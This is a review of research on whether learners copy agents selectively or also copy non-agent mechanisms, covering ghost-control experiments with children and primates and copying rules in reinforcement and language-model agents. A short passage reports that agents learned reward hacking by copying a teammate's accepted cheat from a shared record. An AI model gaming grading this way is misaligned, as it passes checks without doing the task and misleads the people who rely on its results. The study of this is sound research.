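# Selective imitation of agents and non-agents in multi-agent learning

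## What agent-selective imitation is

Agent-selective imitation is copying a movement or output when another agent produced it, but not when a mechanism produced the same one. For example, a learner watches another agent push a lever left on a box where the lever can move left or right. On another day, it sees the lever move left over the same distance and at the same speed, driven by a hidden motor. The learner is agent-selective if it pushes the lever left after watching the agent but does nothing in particular after the motor moved it. If it pushes left both times, it is copying the movement regardless of the source.

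Comparative psychologists, who study learning across species, devised this kind of test to find out what animals learn from watching one another. Designers of artificial learners now have reason to run it too. When many AI agents work side by side, a strategy can spread from one agent to others through observation, messages or shared work. This spread, called propagation, may follow different routes depending on whether the learners copy only other agents or also copy any log or output they can see.

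### Agents, mechanisms and kinds of copying

An agent is a system that chooses its actions based on its goals and what it observes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for agency from earlier work: the system has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to what it senses in order to reach that goal. A non-agent mechanism is a source of movement or output that pursues no goal of its own, such as a motor, the wind or a random process. A log with no named author also counts as a non-agent mechanism, even though an agent may have written it, because the learner cannot see any agent producing it.

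The border between agents and non-agents is not sharp. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask whether a system is more simply described by its goal or by a mapping from its inputs to its outputs. For a falling stone, Newtonian physics predicts the path more easily than a wish to reach the ground. For a network that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally short. Abel and colleagues go further and argue that a system has agency only relative to a frame, meaning a prior choice of where its boundary lies and what counts as a goal. An experimenter can work around this by choosing clear cases and stating what makes one source an agent and the other a mechanism. A motor on a timer is a safer choice as the mechanism than a robot that runs a fixed script.

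The demonstrator is whatever the learner watches, whether or not it is an agent, so the hidden motor is a demonstrator too. Social learning is any learning helped by observing others or what they leave behind. Hopper, Lambeth and colleagues use the term in this broad sense in *The importance of witnessed agency in chimpanzee social learning of tool use*, and include what an animal learns from the results of others' actions. Zentall defines it more narrowly in *Perspectives on Observational Learning in Animals* (2012) and would exclude learning about how the environment works, because an animal could learn that with no other animal present.

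Within social learning, imitation is reproducing the observed action, and emulation is reproducing the observed result by whatever action the learner chooses. Zentall's review describes an example of each. Japanese quail watched another quail peck or step on a small metal plate to get food. The plate moved the same way in both cases, yet the observers tended to use the same body part as the bird they had watched. This is imitation, because the plate's movement alone could not have shown them which body part to use. Chimpanzees that saw a person pour water into a tube to float a peanut within reach got the peanut by spitting water into the tube. This is emulation, because they reproduced the result with a different action.

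Local enhancement can be mistaken for either of these. In local enhancement, another's activity draws the learner's attention to a place, and the learner then works out for itself what to do there. When the activity draws attention to an object instead, psychologists call it stimulus enhancement. Zentall retells Konrad Lorenz's observation that penned ducks may ignore a hole in the fence until they happen to be near another duck as it escapes. The escaping duck may only draw attention to the hole, and Zentall asks whether a ball rolling through it would have the same effect.

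The two-way lever solves part of this problem. A learner whose attention has only been drawn to the lever should push it left and right about as often as it would have anyway, so a shift towards the demonstrated direction needs another explanation. Experimenters have used the same logic with an overhead pole that rats can push either way, and with the Slide-box, a box with a door that opens to the left or the right, which *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning* describes. But a shift in direction does not distinguish imitation from emulation. A learner may push left because it copies the push, or because it has learned that food appears when the lever goes left. The experimenter needs two actions with the same result to tell these apart, as with the quail.

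### How artificial learners come to copy

A reinforcement learner acquires its behaviour from reward, a number that the environment returns after each action and that the learner is built to maximise over time. What it acquires is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, or state. Noble and Franks (2003), in *Social Learning in a Multi-Agent System*, used a common method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run payoff of taking action a in state s. After each action the learner corrects the estimate:

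Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ sets the weight given to future rewards. Noble and Franks set α at 0.1 and γ at 0.5. Suppose that pushing the lever left has an initial estimate of 0 and gives a reward of 10, with no future reward to add. One push raises the estimate to 1, a second raises it to 1.9, and further pushes bring it closer to 10. Their agents took the action with the highest estimate, except that one time in five they acted at random so that they would also try new actions.

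Noble and Franks then added copying as separate rules. Under contagion, an agent had a 10% chance of doing whatever another agent present had just done. Under emulation, an agent that saw another agent receive a payoff shifted its own estimates for every action in its current state. Under imitation, it shifted only its estimate for the action the other agent had taken, in the state the other agent had been in. Agents earned more with emulation alone than with imitation alone, apparently because emulation kept them exploring around rewarding objects, though Noble and Franks tie the result to the details of their simulated world. Unlike the Q-learning rule itself, all three rules require another agent to be present, so the programmers wrote the selectivity in by hand.

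A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that some of the text it produces takes effect as actions, such as editing a file. Its weights ordinarily stay fixed after training, so it copies from its context instead. The context is the text the model receives at each step, which may include messages from other agents, logs and records of earlier tasks. Part of the mechanism for this copying is known. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predict that the token that followed it will come next. If "lever left" appears earlier in the context, a new "lever" makes "left" more likely. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a second set of heads that copy whole words by meaning.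 When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. Neither account of these heads includes who wrote the text as a factor, although other parts of a model may well use that information.

The effect appears in whole agents. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents with a store of past tasks follow a retrieved record more closely when its task is more similar to the new one, and that faulty records degrade their later work. Agents can also pick up reward hacking this way, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat from a shared record.

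### The three conditions and the measure

A test of selectivity needs three conditions. In the agent demonstration, the learner watches an agent perform the action. In the matched non-agent demonstration, which psychologists call a ghost control, it sees the same movement or result with no visible agent producing it. In the third condition, it sees no demonstration. This condition is needed because a learner may perform the action from habit or by luck, and the mere presence of other animals can speed up learning. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* therefore asks what the comparison is whenever an animal seems to learn from another.

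Subiaul, Vonk and Rutherford (2011), in *The Ghosts in the Computer*, tested four-year-olds in three conditions. The children had to touch three pictures on a screen in the right order. They learned the order by trial and error, from an experimenter who showed it to them, or from the computer, which flashed a border around each picture in turn.

The same design can be used with text. In one condition a named speaker asserts an answer, in another the same answer appears with no speaker, and in a third the experimenter only asks the question again. Source attribution is what the learner is told, or can see, about who or what produced an action or answer. The speaker-free floor is the rate at which a model adopts an asserted answer when no speaker is named. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found this rate to be high.

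The copying rate is the share of trials in which the learner does what was shown. In trials with no demonstration, it is how often the learner does the same thing unprompted. Agent-selectivity is the copying rate when the source is an agent minus the copying rate when the source is a matched non-agent.

Suppose learners push the lever left in 60% of trials after watching an agent, 35% after watching the motor, and 20% after watching nothing. The total effect of watching an agent is 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points. Of these, 35 − 20 = 15 points don't require an agent, since the motor produces them too. Agent-selectivity is the remaining 60 − 35 = 25 points, which are specific to the agent. Without the motor condition, an experimenter would attribute all 40 points to the agent.

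The selectivity figure alone is not enough to describe a learner. Rates of 45%, 20% and 20% also give 25 points, but that learner learns nothing from the motor. A learner with rates of 60%, 60% and 20% has a selectivity of zero even though it copies a great deal. The split also assumes that the lever's movement contributes the same amount whether or not an agent is pushing it. If the agent's body distracts the learner from the lever, the 15 and the 25 no longer cleanly separate the effect of the movement from the effect of the agent.

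Removing the agent from a demonstration usually removes other things too. In a ghost control of a physical task, the learner sees no bodily action, so it can emulate but has no action to imitate. *Social Models Enhance Apes' Memory for Novel Events* adds that a display without a model offers less to look at and may hold attention less well. According to *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, ghost controls also tend to lack information about goals and the company of another animal. Zentall points out that the usual ghost control omits the sight of a demonstrator being fed. Experimenters can add an idle companion and feed it, but the companion may then distract the learner, and Zentall doubts that an ideal control exists for this procedure.

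Research on automatic imitation in people suggests how much the match can matter. People respond faster when a hand in view makes the movement they are about to make than when it makes a different one, and researchers use the difference in response time to measure copying. Wilt, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic imitation is modulated by stimulus clarity but not by animacy*, reviewed experiments that compared human with non-human movement. Those that found stronger copying of human movement tended to compare a hand with something much plainer, such as a moving square. Experiments that matched the two closely, for instance a moving finger and a moving pen, did not find this advantage. Some of the 25 points in the lever example could also disappear with a closer match. Software allows a closer match than a laboratory box does, because an experimenter can replay the same path across a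 grid, or the same lines of text, and change only the source.

### Three claims that are easily confused

The weakest claim is that the learner copies agents, and comparing agent demonstration with no demonstration is enough to support it. The lever learner passes this test, at 60% with an agent demonstration and 20% without one, but a learner that copied motors as readily as agents would pass too.

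The claim that a learner copies only agents requires two results. Its copying rate must be higher with the agent than with the matched mechanism, and its rate with the mechanism must be no higher than with no demonstration. The lever learner fails the second condition because the motor raises its rate from 20% to 35%. It prefers agents but doesn't copy only them. In a small experiment with 20 learners per condition and one trial each, roughly the group size in Subiaul and colleagues' study, the motor's 15-point effect would have a 95% margin of error of about 27 points either way. Such an experiment would often miss the effect, and researchers might conclude that the learner ignores motors.

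Even a large, well-matched selectivity score does not establish that the learner copies because it represents the source as an agent. Zentall imagines a rat that learns to follow another rat to food in a maze, and then imagines replacing the leader with a block of wood on a string. If the follower learns faster from the live rat, the reason might only be that a rat is easier to notice than a block. *Social learning through associative processes* offers a theory in which enhancement and emulation follow from ordinary associative learning. The theory assumes that animals find it inherently rewarding to approach and explore social stimuli, such as other animals, and allows that these stimuli may also have gained value through earlier experience. A reinforcement learner could likewise learn to copy anything with the colour or shape of its past partners without any notion of a goal.

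Researchers can test this claim by keeping the display identical and varying only what the learner believes about its source. Before the ghost control, Subiaul and colleagues read children a script that presented the computer as animate, presented it as a machine, or did neither. In *The shaping of social perception by stimulus and knowledge cues*, Cross, Ramsey and colleagues (2016) showed adults a ten-minute mock documentary to make them believe that some animations were recorded human movement and others were computer-generated, when all came from the same software. They excluded six of 29 volunteers who did not believe the story. They measured brain activity rather than copying, but they also review studies of copying. In one of these, people showed more automatic imitation when they thought a hand was human than when they thought it was wooden.

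Other experiments test whether selectivity depends on belief. *Automatic imitation of human and computer-generated vocal stimuli* (Wilt, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one by Press and colleagues that varied both the hand people watched and what they were told about it. A real human hand produced an automatic imitation effect of 15 milliseconds when people were told it was human and 14 when they were told it was robotic. A real robotic hand produced an effect of 5 milliseconds under either label. People were selective for the human hand, and their beliefs about it made almost no difference. A study by Longo and colleagues suggests that belief can matter. Finger movements that no real hand could make produced an effect of 8 milliseconds, which fell to 1 once the experimenters had told people that some of the movements were impossible.

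The belief comparison is easy to run on a language model, since one line of text can attribute the same answer to a colleague, to a random generator or to nobody. But the attribution is itself part of the input, and a model may respond to the word "colleague" because of the contexts in which that word appeared in its training text. A change in copying under one label is therefore weak evidence that the model represents an agent. The evidence would be stronger if quite different signs of agency, including ones unlikely to occur in training, all changed the copying rate in the same direction.

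## What ghost controls found in children and other animals

Comparative psychologists have run ghost controls since the 1970s, although the name dates from 2002, according to *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning*. Their subjects have included rats, birds, dogs, monkeys, apes and children. Most of the experimenters wanted to distinguish imitation from emulation, which is different from testing whether the source of a movement matters to the animal. An animal that only emulates should do as well after seeing a door slide open by itself as after seeing another animal slide it, while an imitator should do worse when the door moves by itself.

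Ghost controls remove both the agent and its action, so a drop in copying could come from the loss of either. This makes the results hard to interpret as evidence on agent-selectivity.

### How experimenters hide the agent

Experimenters usually move a physical apparatus with fishing line. On the Slide-box, an experimenter ties clear line to one side of the door and pulls, so the watching animal sees the door slide and the food appear behind it. A hidden motor would work equally well. On a touchscreen, the computer marks the correct pictures itself, for example with flashing borders, as Subiaul and colleagues did.

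Some experimenters instead use a visible mechanical device, such as a pair of pincers or a claw. The learner then sees the device carry out the whole movement and not only its result, which is a closer match to seeing a human hand do it. In most of these displays a person still causes the movement out of sight, so the control is weaker if the learner can see a helper.

### A person and a device making the same movement

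In the best-known study of this kind, *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried to do something with an object and failed. For example, the adult pulled outward on both ends of a dumbbell-shaped toy, but one hand slipped off. The infants never saw the toy come apart, yet they tended to pull it apart themselves. In a second experiment, a mechanical device with two pincers traced the same movements on the toy, including the slip. Infants who watched the device did not show the same tendency to pull the toy apart.

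The toy moved in the same way in both displays, so its movement alone cannot explain the difference. After watching the adult, the infants completed an act that nobody had shown them, whereas an infant who copied the adult exactly would have pulled and let one hand slip. The experiment therefore did not measure copying itself, but it is evidence that the infants inferred a goal more readily from a person's movements than from a device's.

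Familiarity is a rival explanation. By 18 months an infant has constantly seen and used hands but has probably never seen a pair of pincers. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* (Fields, 2014) describes how experience of an action affects infants' copying. Three-month-olds who had practised picking up objects with sticky mittens could imitate an adult's grasp, while infants who wore the mittens without practice could not.

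Fields and Subiaul and colleagues describe follow-up work that changed the device instead of repeating Meltzoff's experiment. This work suggests that infants will imitate something that lacks a human body. Fields reports that nine-month-olds will imitate a mechanical device, provided that they perceive it as an agent. A face can make an object look like an agent, but so can movement alone. In one experiment, infants aged six and a half months watched a plain block go round an obstacle to reach a target. They later looked longer when the block made a pointless detour, as though they had expected it to be efficient, but only if it had previously used two equally efficient routes instead of always the same one. Even 18-month-olds did not perceive an object as an agent just because it moved under its own power.

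Robots fall somewhere between agents and non-agents. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review of studies with infants and toddlers, reports that infants of six and a half months could identify the goal of a humanoid robot's action. However, 17-month-olds followed a person's gaze more often than a robot's. Infants may treat some machines as agents, so an experimenter who uses a machine as the non-agent has to check how the learner sees it.

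### Doors, tools and nuts

Experiments with older children and apes have mostly used boxes that contain food or toys. *Observational learning in chimpanzees and children studied through ‘ghost’ conditions* (Hopper, Lambeth and colleagues, 2008) used the Slide-box with both species. The study tested 40 chimpanzees and 40 children aged three to four, according to the University of St Andrews' press summary, *Chimpanzees and children*. Eight chimpanzees and eight children each watched alone as the door moved on its line, and all 16 then opened it at least once.

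A child or chimpanzee can open the door without copying the direction in which it moved. In the work that Subiaul and colleagues review, children of this age copied the direction with or without a visible demonstrator. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* reports that chimpanzees copied it only on their first attempt, and only when another chimpanzee had been in the room during the display. They copied more strongly after watching a chimpanzee push the door. In *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee*, Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues (2009) used results like these to question the common view that chimpanzees are emulators, since an emulator ought to learn from the movement of the door.

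The contrast looks much sharper in squirrel monkeys. *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning* reports an experiment in which a trained monkey in each of two groups pushed the Slide-box door while its companions watched. Of the 21 observers, 14 (67%) later opened the door themselves. Eight other monkeys each watched the fishing line move the door 20 times and received the mealworm behind it after every fifth movement. None of them opened the door.

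Most of that gap cannot be attributed to the demonstrator. In another group of 13 monkeys, which had the box but no trained model, seven (54%) opened it. Watching a trained monkey therefore raised a group's success rate by only about 13 percentage points. The monkeys in the ghost control were alone and had ten minutes with the box, while the groups had ten 20-minute sessions. Being alone probably mattered more than having less time, because six of the 13 monkeys without a model succeeded within their first ten minutes.

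The experimenters did not test lone monkeys without any demonstration, so the ghost result has no proper baseline. The sample of eight monkeys was also very small. If 31% of lone monkeys could open the door, all eight would still fail about one time in 20. The success rate was 29% among monkeys who were given the box in pairs with no demonstration.

The direction of the pushes is better evidence of copying. Observers in the group with a push-right model nearly always pushed right, while the unaided group pushed left 62% of the time. But in the push-right group's ten main sessions, a dominant female and her daughter made 98% of the observers' pushes, and the push-left group did not differ reliably from the unaided group. The monkeys in the ghost condition never moved the door, so they provide no evidence on direction. The experimenters suspected that the observers had copied the movement of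 the door, and that having company had encouraged them to try the box. If so, a ghost display might have worked on a monkey with a companion, and the experimenters recommended testing this.

Hopper and colleagues had the same concern about chimpanzees and used a harder task that required a tool. Chimpanzees tested alone had failed to learn it from a ghost display, so the experimenters showed the display to chimpanzees in their home groups. None solved the task before or after the display. The same animals then saw a person use the tool, and later a video of a chimpanzee using it, with limited success. By the end of a final phase with a live chimpanzee as the model, 83% had succeeded. Because the demonstrations came in a fixed order, the live model's effect can't be separated from that of the earlier ones, but the contrast with the ghost display is still large. *Observational learning of tool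 use in children* (2010) similarly concludes that children learn complex tool use partly through imitation, not emulation alone.

A ghost control is also uninformative when the task is so hard that animals fail even after watching a person do it. Neadle, Bandini and Tennie (2020), in *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, gave 13 chimpanzees a wooden hammer, a log as an anvil, and macadamia nuts. They began with no demonstration, then left opened nuts on the anvil, then cracked nuts in front of the animals by dropping a hammer attached to fishing line, and finally had a person crack nuts by hand. The last two stages each had five sessions with up to 30 demonstrations. No chimpanzee tried to crack a nut with a tool at any stage, although some cracked nuts with their teeth.

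The chimpanzees copied neither the agent nor the ghost. This cannot show that they treat the two alike, because a learner that copies nothing cannot copy selectively. The ghost control was also weak because people were present. A keeper steadied the hammer before it fell and handed over the cracked nut, while the experimenter stood beside the anvil.

### Choices shown on a screen

Computers allow a closer match between the ghost condition and a live demonstration. Ferrucci, Nougaret and Genovesio (2019), in *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition*, trained three rhesus macaques to choose between two objects on a touchscreen, only one of which brought a reward. Each session had five such pairs, each shown six times. The monkey, a person or the computer made the first choice for each pair, more or less at random. The monkey received the reward for every correct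 choice, including those made by the person or the computer.

The second time a pair came up, a monkey that guessed would have been right 50% of the time. The three monkeys were right 71%, 86% and 76% of the time after a person's choice, and 63%, 75% and 75% after the computer's. All three had clearly learned from the computer. Only the second monkey's 11-point advantage after a person's choice was statistically reliable.

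These scores measure learning rather than copying, because when the person or the computer had chosen the wrong object, the monkey needed to pick the other one. Two of the three monkeys did better after seeing a mistake than after seeing a correct choice. They were using the demonstration to find out which object was rewarded.

In an earlier experiment by Subiaul and others, two macaques had to learn the order in which to touch a set of pictures, and they did not learn it from a ghost display. Ferrucci and colleagues point out that those monkeys had to watch a screen in an empty neighbouring chamber and received no reward during the display. In the newer experiment, the monkey's head was fixed facing its own screen, where the display appeared, and each correct choice brought the monkey a reward. The newer task was also simpler, which may have helped.

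Subiaul and colleagues then ran experiments with children, varying both the ghost display and what the children heard about it. They measured whether a child touched all three pictures in the right order on the first attempt, which would happen about 17% of the time by guessing. In the first experiment, every child practised on the computer for about five minutes and then worked on a new list in each of the three conditions. Children in the second and third experiments had no practice.

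| Experiment and group | Children | No demonstration | Computer | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Practised; heard only "watch the computer" | 18 | 6% | 50% | 67% |
| 1. Practised; heard that the computer was alive | 14 | 21% | 43% | 57% |
| 1. Practised; heard that it needed power | 17 | 39% | 50% | 69% |
| 2. No practice; three versions of the computer display | 60 | not tested | 5%, 11%, 11% | not tested |
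| 3. No practice; border flashed on the picture touched | 20 | not tested | not tested | 65% |
| 3. No practice; border flashed on another picture | 20 | not tested | not tested | 35% |

Success rates in the first experiment, averaged over its 49 children, were about 22% with no demonstration, 48% after the computer's demonstration and 65% after the person's. The 17-point difference between person and computer was not statistically reliable in any of the three groups, and extra practice may explain part of it because the person always came last. Without practice, children showed no measurable learning from the computer but learned from a person about as well as the practised children had. Even when the border flashed on the wrong picture, 35% followed the person's touches correctly, though this result fell just short of statistical reliability.

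Adults who know the format may not need to see a person. In *Neural responses when learning spatial and object sequencing tasks via imitation*, Renner, White and colleagues (2018) gave 19 adults a similar task in a brain scanner after 48 practice trials. The adults saw a hand move a joystick to select the pictures, saw the same selections without the hand, or read the names of the pictures in order, all with the same timing. The kind of display didn't affect how fast they responded when the order depended on the pictures' identities, but it did when the order depended on their locations.

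### Why ghost displays teach less

One explanation for weak copying is that an observer cannot infer a goal from an object that moves by itself. Meltzoff's results with infants fit this explanation. So do the results of *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, in which chimpanzees succeeded at floating a peanut with water as often after watching a person pour water from a bottle as after watching a chimpanzee spit it. The goal was clear in both cases, but the experiment had no ghost control, so it cannot show that seeing a goal helped.

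Learners failed to learn from several displays that clearly showed the reward. The Slide-box door uncovered a mealworm, and the computer played a short clip of a jumping man as a reward for each finished list. If learners failed because a goal was missing, they must need to see someone pursuing the goal, not only a worthwhile result. This explanation is then very close to the idea that learners need to see an agent.

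The lack of a companion explains more of the animal data. It can explain why lone squirrel monkeys left the box alone, and why chimpanzees matched the movement of the Slide-box door only when another chimpanzee was in the room. It cannot explain why the tool-using chimpanzees failed, since they watched the ghost display among their group mates, or why the unpractised four-year-olds failed, since an experimenter was with them. Company seems to make an animal more willing to try an apparatus, which helps when the task requires little else.

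A ghost display may also hold attention less well, which could easily have affected the macaques that had to watch an empty chamber. *Social Models Enhance Apes’ Memory for Novel Events* reports a direct test with two gorillas and five chimpanzees. The apes watched videos in which a hand or a mechanical claw built a tower of three blocks at the same speed. They looked at both for about the same time, on average 7.5 seconds for the hand and 6.9 for the claw. They then saw pictures of that tower and a new one side by side. After the hand video, all seven looked longer at the new tower, a sign that they remembered the old one, but only four did so after the claw video.

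The researchers concluded that an agent improves memory without attracting more attention. The evidence on attention is reasonable for these videos, but the evidence on memory is weak because the apes on average favoured the new tower in both conditions. They favoured it by 19 percentage points of their viewing time after watching the hand and by 13 after watching the claw, and the analysis found no reliable difference between the two preferences. The experiment did not test copying.

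The remaining explanation is that learners copy less because they do not see an agent. Subiaul and colleagues expected children to learn more from the computer the more they thought of it as an agent. In a pilot study, children who heard that the computer was alive and "like you and me" learned from it, while children who heard that it was just a machine did not. But the second group also heard that "it doesn't matter what the computer does", which is a good reason to ignore it. When the researchers removed such remarks for the first of the three experiments, the groups learned about equally well from the computer.

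That result is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because the new scripts hardly changed what the children believed. Afterwards the children answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether the computer was alive and acted for itself. Children told that it was alive gave an average of 4.00 answers that treated it as an agent, and children told that it needed power gave 4.05. Subiaul and colleagues concluded that all the children had attributed agency to the computer, since their scores were well above zero. But random answers would have averaged 4.5, so the scores do not really establish this.

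The comparison between the first two experiments is stronger evidence against the idea. Children without practice scored between 3.2 and 4.1 on the same questions, much like those with practice, but their success rate after the computer display was about 9%, compared with about 48% for the practised children. Individual children who scored higher also did not learn reliably better. In the group that heard the computer was alive, the correlation between score and learning was 0.44, but with only 14 children it could easily have been chance. Seeing the computer as an agent, at least to the extent that these children did, was evidently not enough for them to learn from it.

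Practice did differ, which suggests an explanation that doesn't involve agents. During practice, a border flashed around each picture that a child touched, so the child learned that a border stood for a touch. Without practice, the child had no way to know what the computer's borders meant, while a person's finger on a picture needed no explanation. The practised adults in Renner and colleagues' study and the trained macaques in Ferrucci and colleagues' study also knew what their displays meant. This explanation works less well for a sliding door, whose movement doesn't stand for anything else, so ghost controls probably fail for different reasons in different tasks.

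### What a fair comparison has to match

Children and other primates often learn more when an agent produces a result than when the same result occurs without one, particularly if the task is complex or the display unfamiliar. Evidence that any of them copies only agents is much weaker. Macaques and practised four-year-olds learned from computers, and young children copied doors that moved by themselves. The tool-using chimpanzees come closest to learning only from agents, since none succeeded after the ghost display, but that display left out the action as well as the agent. Meltzoff's device performed the action, but infants had never used such a device.

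The four-year-olds also show that the size of the gap can depend on recent training. The person's advantage over the computer was about 17 points after five minutes of practice and 56 points without it, though the second figure compares different children. Likewise, an artificial learner that has met other agents throughout its training but never a moving marker may appear agent-selective only because it cannot interpret the marker. The experimenter should give it equal practice with both displays, or at least check that it can use the non-agent display when nothing else is available.

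Several other confounds carry over to software. An agent on a grid is an extra object in the learner's view, like the companion in the room, so a bystander should be present in both conditions or in neither. Both displays should show the whole sequence of actions, not only its result. The reward should go to the same recipient at the same moment in both conditions, because the macaques learned a lot when they received it themselves.

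The task must leave room for copying to rise or fall, which nut-cracking did not. The experiment also needs a no-demonstration condition run under the same circumstances as the ghost condition, which the squirrel monkey experiment lacked. If only a label separates agent from mechanism, the label should not also hint at whether the source is worth following, as it did in the pilot script. The experimenter also needs to confirm that the label changed how the learner classifies the source, because otherwise the experiment cannot test whether the classification affects copying.

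## Why a reward-trained learner may copy anything that moves usefully

Programmers have made reinforcement learners copy either by writing a copying rule into the learner, as Noble and Franks did, or by putting a skilled partner in its world and letting reward, rather than a rule, determine whether the learner follows it. Most of this work is several years old and used tables of values or small networks on navigation tasks. The demonstrators were almost always agents or programs standing in for agents, so the results do not show how the learners would have responded to a mechanism. But the learning rules can be inspected, and most would work just as well if the demonstrator were not an agent.

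### Borrowing value from another's path

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2003) describes a learner that watches a "mentor" move through the same set of states. A mentor is any agent the learner can learn from, even one that is unaware of the learner or unwilling to help it. The learner sees how the mentor's state changes but not which action the mentor chose. The two need not share a goal, because the learner knows in advance how much reward each state would bring it.

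The learner keeps two sets of estimates. From its own experience it estimates Pr_o(s, a, t), the probability that its action a leads from state s to state t. From watching, it estimates Pr_m(s, t), the share of the mentor's moves out of s that ended in t. An ordinary learner of this kind values a state by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever its best action is likely to lead. Price and Boutilier added the mentor's move as one more option:

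V(s) = R(s) + γ max { max over a of Σ Pr_o(s, a, t) V(t), Σ Pr_m(s, t) V(t) }

Both sums run over the possible next states t, and R is the learner's own reward. Suppose that a state brings no immediate reward and that γ is 0.9. The learner has hardly tried its own actions there and estimates that the best of them leads to states worth 2 on average, but it has observed the mentor go from there to a neighbouring state worth 10 every time. The ordinary update would value the first state at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the augmented update would value it at 0.9 × 10 = 9. The higher value makes the learner more likely to go to the first state, where it favours whichever of its actions has produced the outcomes most like the mentor's. This is closer to emulation than to imitation, since the learner reproduces a change of state and must find the action itself.

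The method can save a lot of exploration. In a maze of 25 by 25 cells with a shortest route of 133 steps, a learner with a mentor had reliable values after about 20,000 steps, while a learner without one took about 200,000 and had not reached the goal in its first 20,000. In another maze, the mentor had a different goal, but its path ran through a dangerous shortcut that the learner could use. The learner had already found a long, safe route to its own goal, but after it discovered the shortcut from the mentor's path, it reached the goal almost twice as often.

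The update does not require the mentor to be an agent. If a trolley on a fixed track passed through the same cells in the same order, Pr_m would be the same and so would the learner's head start. The main formal requirement is that wherever the mentor makes a move, the learner has some action that leads to the same next states with the same probabilities. The trolley meets this requirement if it moves one cell at a time in directions that the learner can also take. Price and Boutilier also assume that the mentor's behaviour does not change over time, which fits a trolley better than it fits most agents.

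An expert's goals still affect how useful its path is, because experts tend to pass through states worth reaching. But a learner can learn something about how the world works from any movement it can reproduce. Price and Boutilier found that somewhat random mentors gave broader guidance, because they visited more of the grid.

If the mentor can make a move that the learner cannot, the learner overvalues the state where the mentor made it and may keep returning there. To prevent this, Price and Boutilier added a feasibility test. The learner compares the mentor's move with the effects of each of its own actions, and once it is confident that none of them matches, it ignores the mentor in that state. Until then, it assumes that it can copy the move. The test depends on whether the learner can reproduce a movement, regardless of whether an agent made it. On a grid where the learner moves only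 north, south, east and west, the test would reject both a leaf that the wind blows diagonally and an agent that walks diagonally, but it would accept the trolley.

Simulations from April 2026 show how little a copying rule needs. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, put learners in a walled grid of 10 by 10 cells with four sites worth 0, 25, 50 or 75 points. An expert was present for the first 10 of 20 episodes. The learners never tried to infer its goals or beliefs. Some used decision biasing, which mixes the learner's own choice with whichever action would bring it closest to the expert's last known position. Others used value shaping, which adds a fixed bonus κ to the learner's estimate for each action that the expert takes:

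Q(s_expert, a_expert) ← Q(s_expert, a_expert) + κ

Across 1,000 simulations, both rules beat solitary learning while the expert was present, and value shaping matched the expert's performance. After the expert left, decision-biasing learners without an internal model of the grid did worse than comparable solitary learners, probably because following had kept them from exploring. Decision-biasing learners that built a model kept improving, and their models were closer to the expert's than a solitary learner's was, even though they had only followed the expert.

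Both rules could run on a drifting marker, although Keßler and colleagues did not include a non-agent condition. Decision biasing needs only a position, and while value shaping needs an action, a program can record a one-cell upward move on a grid as "up" whatever caused it. The results also weaken one argument for agent-selectivity, because a learner may acquire much of an expert's knowledge without representing the expert as something with goals.

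### Learners with no copying rule

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) trained a learner without a copying rule. The learner shared a two-room layout with a teacher. The goal was in one of eight corners, chosen at random in each episode, and only the teacher always knew which. The learner earned reward for reaching the goal and nothing for following the teacher. In the first experiments, it saw the whole layout as a stack of separate maps for the walls, its own position, the teacher's position and sometimes the goal. The map of the teacher's position showed where the teacher was but not what kind of thing it was.

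Borsa and colleagues treat the teacher as part of the environment, and their mathematics makes this explicit. They split the state into a part c that the learner can control and a part n that it cannot, which includes the teacher. The probability of the next state is then a product of two factors:

P(c′, n′ | c, n, a) = P(c′ | c, a) × P_teacher(n′ | n)

The first factor describes how the learner's action a changes its own situation, and the second describes how the teacher moves regardless of what the learner does. As long as the second factor does not change over time, the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. That factor could also describe a ball rolling across a sloping floor. If the goal were always in the lowest corner, following the ball would earn reward for the same reason that following the teacher does.

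When the learner could see the goal on its map, the teacher made no difference to its final performance. When the goal was hidden, the learner learned to use the teacher and reached the goal in fewer steps than it could alone. In the largest training layout, solitary learners sometimes failed to find the hidden goal, while learners with a teacher found it quickly in nearly every episode. They got as close to the teacher as possible and followed it. This strategy also worked in a nine-room layout without further training.

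Reward alone is not always enough to make a learner follow others. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) describes Goal Cycle, a grid world where agents visit three identical tiles in a hidden order. An agent earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and for each later tile in the right order, and loses 1.5 points for a wrong tile. Ordinary reinforcement learners gained nothing from the experts around them, and every learner settled on visiting a single tile and stopping.

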